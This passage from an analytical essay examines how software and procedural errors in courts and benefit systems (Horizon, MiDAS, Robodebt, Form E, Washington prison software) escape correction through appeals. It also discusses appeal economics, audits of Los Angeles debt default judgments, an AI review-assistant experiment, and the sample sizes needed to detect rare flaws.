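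The repair went ahead after a newly hired head of information technology looked into it in November 2015, and the department finished it in January 2016. In 2015, while the repair was still delayed, prisoners whom the state had released too early killed two people, according to TVW's *Gov. Jay Inslee releases investigation report into DOC sentencing error* (2016).

### Two faults in the English courts

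Divorcing couples in England and Wales disclose their finances on Form E. The official online version calculated a person's net assets automatically but failed to deduct certain debts, so some people looked richer than they were. Vara (2016), the minister responsible, told Parliament in a statement titled *Family Justice* that the online form was faulty between April 2011 and January 2012, and again between April 2014 and December 2015.

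AOL's *Divorce couples urged to check information after online form blunder* (2015) reported that Nicola Matheson-Durrant, a lay adviser at a family law clinic in Berkshire, found the error in the online divorce form, Form E, after a client ran into difficulties. She said that no solicitor, barrister or judge in the country had noticed it. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen replied in *Information alert for divorcing spouses* that most solicitors use other software with its own forms. Kim Beatson, a family lawyer, made a similar point in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015).

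If they are right, the error probably fell mainly on people without lawyers, who used the free form and had nobody to check it. These people were also the least likely to appeal. They would first have had to distrust a total that the courts' own form had calculated.

The Ministry of Justice learned of the fault on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later. Court staff then checked all 36,527 cases with a form from the faulty periods and found 3,638 with a wrong total. Of these, 1,403 were still open, so staff could warn the court before it made a final order. The other 2,235 had closed. The courts service wrote to everyone involved in them, explained that the error might have affected the outcome, and offered a free application to reopen the case.

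The investigation also led officials to a similar fault in an old version of Form E1, which people use in some other financial disputes, including claims for children. Staff searched 459 cases and found three with the error, according to *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a letter from Gove, the justice secretary, to a parliamentary committee. An audit like this works well once auditors know what error to look for.

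The same courts service was much less thorough with a fault in the case-management software it introduced in 2018. The software sometimes hid documents, such as medical records, from the case files used in court. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* reported in August 2025 that the tribunal that hears benefit appeals was probably the worst affected.

Senior technical staff had warned managers about problems from 2019 onwards. A March 2024 briefing shows that officials at first rated the risk as high and thought harm to the outcome of cases was "very likely". A team then looked at some of the tribunal's cases from the latest three months. It identified 609 cases with possible problems, investigated 109 of them and found one with a "potentially significant impact". The service concluded that the risk was low and that no further checks were needed.

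One serious problem in 109 cases was a poor reason to stop checking. If the 500 unchecked cases resembled the others, four or five more had a serious problem in those three months alone, and the fault had existed for years. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single case and the team may have chosen the most worrying files to investigate. Checking the remaining 500 would have shown how many cases in that period had a serious problem, and it would have involved far fewer files than the 36,527 that staff searched for Form E.

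An employee made a formal whistleblower complaint, which led to an internal investigation by a senior IT professional from the Prison Service. He or she reported in November 2024 that the full extent of the damage was still unknown because the courts service had never investigated it properly. Managers had not told judges or lawyers because they thought doing so would probably cause more harm than good. The public found out only because someone leaked the report to the BBC.

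The secrecy also explains why appeals did not reveal the fault. A claimant has her own copy of a medical report and assumes the judge has it too. If the ruling does not mention the report, she may conclude that it did not persuade the judge.

The courts service says it found no evidence of any effect on outcomes. It told the Law Gazette that only a small number of documents were inaccessible and that they would have been available in other ways, such as in the parties' own bundles. This is plausible where both sides have lawyers who bring complete bundles, but less reassuring for benefit appeals, in which many people represent themselves. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called for an urgent and comprehensive investigation.

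The BBC's sources also said a separate fault had removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family court cases, including child protection cases. They said the service had fixed the fault without checking whether it had changed the result of any case.

### Averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia

The American and Australian benefit systems made nearly the same mistake by averaging a person's earnings over a long period and treating the average as what the person had earned in each week or fortnight.

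Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her total pay is $6,500, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks. A program that uses this average will record earnings of $500 for each week she truthfully told the agency she had earned nothing, so she will appear to have committed fraud.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the program MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties in about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. The program decided more than 20,000 of these cases on its own. A state review found that 93% of the program's fraud findings were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016).

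Staff had taken some part in the other 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals. The lower error rate suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases may have differed in other ways. Staff were still a weak safeguard, since almost half of the reviewed fraud findings they had accepted were wrong.

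Appeals contributed very little to the correction. The state's hearing system had sent back for review only 0.5% of the cases that were reversed, or about 34. Many people didn't see the accusation in time because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used. They learned of the penalty when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, often after the deadline for an appeal. Claimants and their lawyers finally forced the state to respond with a federal lawsuit in 2015. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, as Bridge Michigan reported.

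Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared while receiving benefits. If the figures did not match, the person had to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before. As with Horizon, many people did not have the evidence they needed to disprove the computer's figure.

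Some people won appeals against Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard them, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly. Tribunal decisions at that level were unpublished and did not bind officials in other cases, so the government corrected those few debts and kept issuing new ones by the same method.

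When people went to the federal courts instead, the government could avoid a ruling by conceding. After Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued, it cancelled her debt and then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. In November 2019 it ended the scheme by conceding, in a case Deanna Amato brought with the help of a legal aid service, that her debt had no lawful basis.

Officials had earlier chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reviewed the scheme and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. In 2020, the government promised to refund about A$720 million on 470,000 debts.

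### Who finds the errors, and who misses them

The table compares the six cases.

| System and role | Flaw | Duration | Cases | Who exposed it | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon: evidence for criminal courts | False shortfalls in branch accounts | Prosecutions from 2000 to 2015 | More than 700 or 900 convictions, depending on the count | Subpostmasters and a trade magazine | Individual appeals, then an Act of Parliament |
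| Washington prison software: carrying out sentences | Double credit for time in jail | 2002 to 2016 | Up to about 3,300 early releases | A victim's family | Review of each file |
| Form E: court form | Some debts missing from net assets | 2011–12 and 2014–15 | 3,638 wrong totals | A lay adviser | Letters and free applications to reopen |
| English case-management software: court files | Documents hidden from view | About 2020 to 2025, with staff warnings from 2019 | Unknown | Staff, then a leak to the BBC | No general review |
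| MiDAS: benefit penalties | Wages averaged over a quarter | 2013 to 2015 | About 50,000 reviewed, many of them wrong | Claimants and their lawyers | Review of each file, then a class settlement |
| Robodebt: benefit debts | Annual income averaged over fortnights | 2015 to 2019 | About 470,000 debts | Recipients and their lawyers | Refunds to the whole group |

Most of the people who exposed these errors knew something independently of the software. Subpostmasters knew they had not stolen anything, and Michigan claimants knew which weeks they had worked. The father in Washington had his own idea of how long his child's attacker should serve. When the people affected had no such knowledge, as with the hidden documents in the English tribunals, only insiders could find the fault.

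A review will usually miss an error in a rule if the reviewer checks only whether staff and software followed that rule. Reviews in Washington and Australia missed errors this way. Washington's auditors checked jail credit according to instructions that omitted the flaw, and Australia's ombudsman examined how the government ran the scheme without ruling on its legal basis. About 3% of Washington's releases were wrong, so even a modest random sample would probably have included a few, but an auditor using the department's formula would have approved them.

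Routine checks can catch errors when staff investigate odd results. In 2018 corrections officials in Washington noticed that some sentences involving supervision after release did not add up. They traced the problem to another software error, which no complaint had yet exposed, and began to review up to 3,500 sentences. The Associated Press (2019) reported that by February 2019 they had found at least a dozen errors, with ten people held too long and two released early.

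That example is a reason not to read too much into the table, which contains only flaws that somebody found. An error that an auditor finds and quietly repairs in its first month rarely leads to an inquiry or a newspaper story, so audits probably catch more than these six cases suggest. Errors that nobody has found are more likely to affect few people, favour those who could complain, or leave no visible sign in the result. The six cases show several ways in which errors survive, but not what share of them do.

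### Reopening cases one at a time or all at once

Once someone has found a flaw, the authorities must decide what to do about decisions that are already final. They can reopen cases one at a time or change the result for everyone in a defined group.

English family courts chose to handle the Form E calculator error through individual applications. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 5A* provides a special form for anyone who wants to change a financial order because of the error, and another for parents and others who say that a faulty toxicology test affected an order about a child.

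It made sense to treat the divorce cases individually. Form E is only one piece of evidence, and later information often replaces it, so many of the 2,235 closed cases probably ended correctly despite the wrong total. A divorce also involves another private party, who may have bought a home with their share of the money. Cancelling every order would have been unfair to thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

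Individual applications can help only people who come forward. In the five weeks after Matheson-Durrant's discovery, only 51 people emailed the courts service about their cases, although the letters had not yet gone out. Even when an application is free, applicants may have to pay a lawyer and restart an argument with a former spouse, with no way to predict what they will gain.

Individual appeals were too slow to clear the Horizon convictions. Courts overturned roughly a hundred between the end of 2020 and early 2024. Some subpostmasters had died, and others no longer trusted the courts enough to appeal. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on the day it became law, without anyone having to apply. The Act covered convictions for theft, fraud and similar offences where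 the person worked in a branch that used Horizon at the time of the alleged offence. Scotland passed its own Act.

Critics objected that courts, not politicians, should decide who is guilty, and that a government could abuse the precedent. Ministers acknowledged that the Act also cleared some people who had stolen money. The government tried to avoid paying compensation to guilty people by requiring claimants to sign a statement of innocence first.

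The case for the Act was still stronger than the objections to it. The Post Office had withheld evidence about the software from all the defendants, and after 20 years the surviving records often could not show who had taken money. Reviewing the cases one by one would have left hundreds of innocent people with convictions for years longer, to preserve a smaller number of convictions that nobody could now prove were sound.

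Michigan's review fell between the two approaches. The agency examined each file, but it reversed every finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Claimants therefore did not have to prove their innocence, and the agency could still confirm findings that had other support. It upheld 7,582 of the cases it had reviewed by May 2017. Other courts and agencies could use the same approach when they know a particular calculation is unreliable.

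Washington's error was more awkward to correct because it had favoured prisoners. Correcting every case in full would have meant sending more than a thousand people back to prison, including some who had been free for years. An earlier court ruling prevented most of these returns by crediting people for each day they had spent in the community after a mistaken release. The Washington Department of Corrections' *Sentencing calculation error 2015* covers 1,530 releases between December 2011 and December 2015. Of the people released, 399 had never owed any time and 1,015 no longer did because of the credit. The department identified the other 116 for return to prison.

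The choice between giving everyone the same remedy and reviewing each case should depend mainly on who would lose if the result changed. The Australian government could refund Robodebt payments to everyone because the money came from its own funds, and a few undeserved refunds would have hurt no other individual. A former spouse or a crime victim has a much stronger claim to a decision based on the facts of the individual case. Either way, the authorities should search for the affected cases themselves, as the English courts did for Form E, because many of the people affected will not know about the error.

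Relief for a whole group also creates unfairness for people it leaves out. The 2024 Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so a subpostmaster who appealed early and lost could be worse off than one who never appealed. It also excluded convictions based on Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, June 2026) reported that the Post Office was raising objections in a Capture appeal, while an influential group argued that there was a clear case that such convictions were unsafe.

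## Why do appeals leave so many errors uncorrected?

An appeal corrects an error only if the losing party learns of the decision, suspects that it is wrong and thinks it is worth challenging. In courts that handle thousands of small debt claims, most defendants never respond, so very few reach a higher court.

### Why appeals ought to work

The standard economic explanation of appeals comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell argued that losing parties can identify a court's mistakes because they often know whether the court got something wrong. Relying on them avoids the expense of checking every decision twice. If people who suffered a mistake appeal and other losers do not, the higher court hears only the cases that need correcting.

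A rational person appeals when the chance of reversal, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of appealing. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003) gives an example with $100,000 at stake, in which the appeal court reverses 80% of mistaken decisions and 30% of correct ones. An appeal is worth $80,000 on average to someone who suffered a mistake, and $30,000 to someone who did not. If appealing costs $50,000, only people who suffered a mistake will appeal.

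Let g be the gain from winning, c the cost of an appeal, q the chance that the court reverses a mistake and r the chance that it reverses a correct decision. When rg < c < qg, losers appeal only if they suffered a mistake. If an appeal costs $10,000, everyone who loses will appeal, and the state could discourage groundless appeals with a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal, and a $50,000 subsidy would lead the people who suffered a mistake to appeal. A suitable fee or subsidy exists whenever q is greater than r.

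Edward Schwartz questioned how appeal judges would behave in the model. If only wronged people appeal, judges could reverse every decision that reaches them, but then people with bad cases would start appealing too. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) answers that appeal judges base their decisions on what happened at trial and do not treat the appeal itself as evidence of a mistake. Courts should be equally wary of inferring that a system with few appeals makes few mistakes.

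In the model, the possibility of appeal also affects how much care the first decision needs. Suppose a mistake does $500,000 of harm, and an appeal costs $150,000 in total and corrects 80% of mistakes. The expected cost of a mistake then falls from $500,000 to $250,000, which is the cost of the appeal plus a fifth of the harm. Shavell concludes that trial courts can be less accurate when appeals exist. By the same argument, the first decision needs to be more accurate where hardly anyone appeals, because it is nearly always final.

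Appeals are also supposed to make judges more careful. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, describes appeals as a threat to adjudicators whose decisions stray too far from what society wants. The threat is weak if the judge knows the defendant will not appear.

Shavell acknowledges that litigants may be unable to tell when a court has made a mistake. His model also assumes that they know about the decision, still have the right to appeal and lose something because of the error. In practice, each of these assumptions is often false.

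### How often people appeal

Appeals are rare in ordinary American courts. In 2005, state courts received about 280,000 appeals and 45.3 million new non-traffic cases, so the rate was well below 1%. In federal courts between 1987 and 1996, appeals equaled about 11% of cases filed and 41% of cases that ended in a judgment. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, attributes the low state rate to the very large number of uncontested and small cases. Such cases are also the easiest for courts to automate.

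Civil appeal rates in Europe looked higher, at about 15% of judgments in France, 18% in Germany and 26% in Spain in the mid-2000s. But those figures exclude appeals from default judgments, so they don't cover debtors who ignored the claim.

About three-quarters of American appeals fail, so many losing parties appeal decisions that were correct, or at least not wrong enough for a higher court to overturn. The reversal rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of decisions that nobody appealed. Those may be more accurate than appealed decisions, since the losing parties accepted them, or less accurate if the losing parties never checked for errors.

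### Defendants who do not respond

Most people sued over a debt in the United States take no part in the case. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020) found that, where figures were available, courts issued default judgments in more than 70% of debt lawsuits. A Michigan commission put the figure at 60% in that state's district courts, according to Bridge Michigan's *Debt collection cases second most common in Michigan district courts*. In California, only 8.8% of defendants in cases brought from 2009 to 2020 filed the written answer needed to avoid a default judgment (The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms Impact*, 2023).

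Some of these defendants may have nothing to say because they owe the money. The Debt Collection Lab, a research project on debt lawsuits, points out that others may never have received proper notice or may not know how to deal with a court. In California, they may also have to pay to respond. Public Citizen's *Raba and Jimenez’s important study* describes research on 2.2 million of the state's court records, which found that 90% of debt cases ended without the defendant's participation.

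Few defendants have a lawyer to advise them. Pew found that more than 90% of consumers in debt cases had none, and CalMatters' *California must end legal abuse of borrowers by collection agencies* (2021) cites a study in which only 2% of California defendants had one.

Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* compared 190,085 cases in four places and found that defendants with lawyers were 91.1% less likely to receive a default judgment. Lawyers probably caused much of this difference, since filing a response is one of the first things they do. But people who find a lawyer already know about the case and intend to fight it, so the figure overstates how much a lawyer would help the average defendant.

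A defendant who discovers a default judgment usually can't appeal directly to a higher court. She must first ask the original court to set the judgment aside. In California, she generally has six months to do so if her excuse is a mistake or neglect. If she learns of the judgment in the eighth month, when her employer starts deducting money from her wages, she may need to prove that she never received the papers.

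### Errors that a defendant cannot recognise

People can recognise some mistakes more easily than others. *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) lists attempts to collect debts that people do not owe, to collect from the wrong person, to collect the wrong amount, and to collect without proof that the collector owns the debt. A man who has never had a credit card knows at once that a judgment against him for credit card debt is wrong, but he is unlikely to know whether a company that bought a debt from another company has shown an unbroken chain of ownership.

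A person may also miss an error because the result seems fair. Suppose a woman in California made her last credit card payment in January 2021, and a debt buyer sues her in June 2025 and wins. She did spend the money, so she may feel that she deserved to lose. But California gives a debt buyer four years from the last payment to sue, so the court should have refused the judgment. She will not appeal unless somebody tells her about the time limit.

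Software can make errors even harder to recognise. Someone ordered to pay €1,312 can compare that amount with the original bill, but the papers may not include the formula used to calculate the interest.

### Appeals that people give up

Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, and a plea bargain often requires the defendant to waive the right to appeal. A federal judge must check that the defendant understands the waiver before accepting the plea. The Supreme Court noted in *Garza v. Idaho* (2019) that no waiver blocks every claim, but a waiver could easily cover a challenge to a faulty risk score.

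Timing makes this worse, because the report containing the risk score usually reaches the defence after the plea and before the sentence. The defendant may therefore give up the right to challenge an error before it is made. He normally gets a lighter charge or sentence in return, but he cannot weigh that benefit against a mistake he has no reason to expect.

People who agree to binding arbitration also give up most of their rights of appeal, often in the small print of a consumer contract.

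### Appeals that cost more than they recover

An appeal can cost more than it recovers, so even a person who is certain to win may be better off accepting the loss. Shavell estimated the cost of a lawyer at $5,000, based on 20 hours at $250 an hour. A defendant wrongly ordered to pay $3,000 would therefore lose $2,000 by hiring a lawyer for an appeal she was sure to win, unless the other side had to pay her costs. Some countries do not allow appeals over small sums, and Shavell named France and Italy as examples in 2003.

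Correcting a software error can benefit society much more than it benefits the person who appeals. The program described earlier charges 400 debtors an extra month's interest. If each loses €12, an appeal that led the court to repair the code would save debtors €4,800 every year. But the debtor who appeals gets only €12 and has no reason to consider the savings to others when deciding whether to appeal.

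### Errors that favour the person who could appeal

The prisoners in Washington State who were released early because of a computer error did not complain, and the victims of their crimes had no right to appeal. Similarly, a creditor will not report that the court awarded too much in a debt case.

Appeals can therefore leave behind a biased set of errors even if the original errors were evenly balanced. For example, software might overcharge 200 debtors and undercharge another 200. A collection company that files thousands of claims will soon notice that it is receiving too little, and its lawyers will object. The overcharged debtors each see only one order, and most won't object. After a year of appeals, the court may have corrected nearly all the errors that hurt creditors and hardly any that helped them. A court that looked only at its appeals would think the software was biased against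 creditors.

Human judges may also adapt to this imbalance. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, uses a formal model to show that a judge with no personal bias can come to favour the party with more resources if she strongly dislikes being reversed. If only the creditor is likely to appeal, she best protects her reputation by granting what the creditor asks. The model does not show how often this happens.

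### The audit of Los Angeles debt judgments

The best evidence on how many errors remain when defendants do not respond comes from the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Court staff review these requests by hand, so the audit measured human errors, not algorithmic ones.

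The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. A team based mostly at Stanford estimated that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case. In that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases, so the attorneys get little help from the other side. That figure comes from the research behind Raba (2023), *One-Sided Litigation*, which also found that creditors obtained a judgment in 57% of the California cases it examined.

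The auditors found that:

- 4% of the 188 cases had major defects that should have prevented a default judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing proof that the company owned the debt;
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount of the judgment;
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before it received a judgment.

One case can have several defects, and a company could probably have fixed most of the errors in the 32% group by amending its papers. Adding these figures together to get almost half would therefore overstate the share of defendants who should have won. The 4% and 10% figures matter more to defendants because they concern whether a person had to pay and how much.

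Law students audited the cases, using instructions that the researchers had written with judges and court attorneys. Three students checked each case independently, and the majority view prevailed. They took 14 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as the court's staff. The students sometimes disagreed, particularly about the date of the last payment, so some of the errors may be debatable.

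About half the cases in the sample were chosen because a company had requested a default judgment, regardless of what the court later decided. The court granted every one of these requests, though the auditors found six with defects that should have barred judgment. Four minutes per case is enough to explain this result without any bias towards creditors.

The researchers estimated that Los Angeles might produce more than a thousand erroneous default judgments a year in debt cases, because a 4% error rate across 30,000 cases would mean 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. The estimate is rough. A sample of 188 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 8%, and the rate may differ when the original lender sues.

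The audit probably missed some errors as well. It tested seven requirements that a reader could check from the documents, but not whether the defendant had received the papers. A judgment against someone who had already paid, or who had never heard of the case, could meet all seven requirements.

### The experiment with an AI assistant

The same researchers built a program, the Default Assistant, to help court staff find these defects. It turns the scanned papers into text, finds the pages relevant to each requirement and uses GPT-4.1, a large language model, to pick out quotations and tables. It then checks that each quotation appears in the file and recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the evidence, but the user makes the decision.

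To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the program marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They also spent about 13 seconds less on each requirement, which made them 25.9% faster. The gains varied with the task.

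| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and four-year time limit | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
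| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address. Each of these requires searching many pages for one fact, which a program can find quickly and a person can then confirm.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, since students without the assistant often rejected valid claims. When they said that the evidence did not support the balance, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students who had the assistant. In the 11 reviews of cases with a defect that should have barred judgment, the assistant raised the number caught only from eight to nine. In the 18 reviews where the company had asked for too much money, it raised the number caught from 11 to 17. These numbers are small, and another set of cases could easily give different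 results.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it had avoided, an example of automation bias. When the researchers changed the defendants' names in 155 cases to suggest a different race or gender, the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They did not test whether addresses or spending patterns might cause bias.

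It is uncertain how much of the benefit would appear in a real court. The students were new to the work, had more than twice as long as court staff and followed a checklist that the court does not normally use. They also used the assistant for only a few hours, and people may check a program less carefully after months of seeing it get things right. The researchers were also testing their own tool. They plan a year-long study with the court.

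### How small chances multiply

An appeal corrects a wrong judgment only if the affected person notices the error, appeals, and wins. The chance of a correction is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given that the previous one happened, so obstacles that each seem modest can together prevent nearly all corrections.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 wrong judgments, suppose that 20% of the losing parties notice the error, 25% of those who notice it appeal, and 60% of those who appeal win. Then 200 parties notice, 50 appeal and 30 win. The other 970 wrong judgments stand, even though more than half of the appeals succeeded.

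The table shows how different reforms would change the result. Every figure in it is invented.

| Arrangement | Notice the error | Challenge it | Win | Judgments corrected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | 20% | 25% | 60% | 30 |
| Perfect appeal court | 20% | 25% | 100% | 50 |
| Free review on request | 20% | 75% | 60% | 90 |
| Automatic review by a careful reviewer | Not needed | Not needed | 60% | 600 |
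| Automatic review by a hurried reviewer | Not needed | Not needed | 10% | 100 |

A perfect appeal court would help only 20 more people, because most errors never reach it. The pattern was similar in a real case, Michigan's MiDAS program, where appeals accounted for only a tiny share of the corrections.

For a rare flaw, the expected number of corrections can fall below one. In the earlier example, the interest formula fails for three debtors a year who made a part payment on 29 February. If each has a 3% chance of getting the error corrected on appeal, there is a 91% chance that all three errors in a given year will go uncorrected. On average, the first successful appeal would come after about 11 years, and the court might still treat the error as a one-off.

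### Free review and automatic referral

Free review would let anyone ask a second person to look at a decision without paying court fees. It would help people who suspect an error but can't justify the cost, including the debtor who is owed €12. It would also attract more people whose decisions were correct, since they would have little to lose by asking. Courts could limit the extra work by keeping each review short.

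In 2010, Shavell similarly proposed letting litigants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review, in which the appeal court decides whether the case deserves a full hearing. In his example, an appeal costs everyone involved a total of $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and reversing a decision is worth $250,000 to society.

If a full appeal costs $100,000 and a person has a 30% chance of winning $250,000, the appeal is not worthwhile, because its expected value is only $75,000. But a preliminary review would reveal a strong case, with a 90% chance of success, a quarter of the time. A full appeal would then be worth $225,000, for a gain of $125,000 after costs. Since this happens a quarter of the time, the preliminary review has an expected value of $31,250, which is more than it costs. Shavell expects that many people who now accept a loss would use a preliminary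 review.

A cheaper or free review still depends on people asking for it, as the free applications over the Form E error did.

Automatic referral sends a decision to a second reviewer without anyone requesting it. The defendant does not have to notice the error, understand the law or find a lawyer, and errors that favour the defendant get the same attention as errors that harm her. But the court loses the saving that Shavell identified, because it has to search for mistakes among the correct decisions.

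A more careful check might be manageable in Los Angeles. At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours of staff time a year. At the auditors' pace of 14 minutes, they would take 7,000 hours. The extra 5,000 hours would require about three full-time lawyers, which seems reasonable if it prevents even a few hundred wrongful judgments. A smaller court could refer only the riskiest cases, such as those in which the defendant never responded and the sum is large.

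Automatic referral corrects an error only if the reviewer then finds it. The Los Angeles court already checks default judgment requests without waiting for a complaint, yet the audit found serious defects in cases the court had approved. More time would help reviewers find defects that are visible in the file, but a second reviewer who used the same faulty interest formula would still miss the errors for the three debtors who paid on 29 February.

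## Can an audit find a rare flaw?

An audit can find a rare flaw, but if auditors read a few hundred randomly chosen files, they will probably miss it. They can improve their chances by looking where the flaw is likely to be or by running invented cases through the software, but both methods require someone to guess what might go wrong.

### How many files must an auditor read?

Let p be the share of cases that a flaw affects, and n the number of files an auditor picks at random. The chance that one file is unaffected is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are unaffected is (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one affected file is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

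For that chance to be 95%, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, so n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. An auditor therefore needs about 300 files for a flaw that affects 1 case in 100, and about 3,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000.

By the same rule, if an auditor reads 300 files and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. In a court with 30,000 cases a year, that rate would mean 300 wrong decisions a year.

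If a flaw affects 1 in 10,000 of those 30,000 cases, it affects three people a year. A random audit of 300 files has about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the rule of thumb gives 30,000 files, the whole caseload. This is too many because the rule ignores that an auditor never draws the same file twice. If she reads a share f of the files, the chance that none of the three cases is among them is (1 − f)^3. This falls to 5% when f is about 63%, or 18,950 files. At 14 minutes a file, the pace of the Los Angeles auditors, reading them would take about 4,400 hours.

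| Share of cases affected | People affected out of 30,000 | Chance that 300 random files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 1,200 | Over 99.9% | About 75 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 26% | About 2,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 3% | About 18,950 |

Repeating a small audit every year raises the chance of including an affected file only slowly. If the flaw affects three new people each year, ten annual audits of 300 files have a 26% chance of including at least one of their files, and reaching 95% would take about 100 years.

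An auditor who draws one of the three cases may still not recognise the flaw, because a single wrong sum looks like a one-off mistake. Two similar errors would suggest a pattern, but the chance that 300 files include two of the three cases is only about 0.03%.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every error in the files she reads. If d is the chance that she spots the error in a flawed file, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With d at one half, an audit of 300 files has a 1.5% chance of finding at least one error. Even if she read all 30,000 files, she would have only an 87.5% chance of spotting at least one of the three errors, so no sample could give her a 95% chance.

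That calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors only by chance. A reviewer who uses the same wrong formula as the software will miss all three errors however many files she reads. Staff who checked jail credit in Washington State in 2013 missed errors for this reason. False alarms also add to the work. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions, she will raise about 190 false alarms in 18,950 files and find, on average, two real errors.

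### Looking where the flaw is likely to be

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the files into groups, or strata, and takes a set number from each, so the sample includes files from small groups even when the caseload is large. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 debtors made a part payment in February, and the flaw affects the three who paid on the 29th. An audit that takes 150 files from the February group and 150 from the rest has a 58% chance of including at least one of the three, compared with 3% for a random audit of the same size.

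The improvement depends on somebody having suspected February payments. If the flaw instead affected three people outside that group, say because they had changed their names during the case, the same audit would have a 1.5% chance of including one of them, half the chance of a simple random sample.

Risk-based sampling ranks files by how likely they are to contain an error, and the auditor reads more of those near the top. A court might rank a file higher if the sum is large, a document is missing or the defendant never responded. The ranking is usually based on errors already found, so auditors who use it tend to find more errors of the same kind.

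A recent change to the software may be a better clue to where a flaw is. Washington's prison department introduced its error when it rewrote its program to comply with a court ruling. If an auditor had worked out her own formula from the ruling and used it to check the program's results for a few dozen of the prisoners it covered, she might have found the error in 2002 instead of 2012.

Both methods distort the estimate of the overall error rate unless the auditor corrects for them. If 15 of the 150 February files are wrong and none of the other 150 are, the sample has a 5% error rate. But a 10% error rate across the 600 February cases means only about 60 errors, so the estimate for the whole court is 0.2%. A court that wants to measure its overall error rate and find unexpected flaws should keep part of each audit random.

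Where applying the law requires only arithmetic, a court may be able to check every order instead of a sample. Programmers who had never seen the original code could write a second program from the statute and use it to recalculate the interest on all 30,000 orders. Staff would then read only the files for which the two programs gave different results. Both teams might misread the statute in the same way, but this is still the best method for finding errors in the orders of debtors who paid on 29 February. Recalculation does not work for a question such as whether a driver behaved reasonably.

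### What counts as an error?

Professional baseball comes close to having an agreed measure of error. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes a radar system that calls balls and strikes in the top minor league. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics of the system accept that it is more accurate. But when a pitch only clips the edge of the strike zone, umpires usually call it a ball, as players expect, although the written rule makes it a strike. So even in baseball, a machine's accuracy depends on whether people want it to apply the written rule or the one umpires follow in practice.

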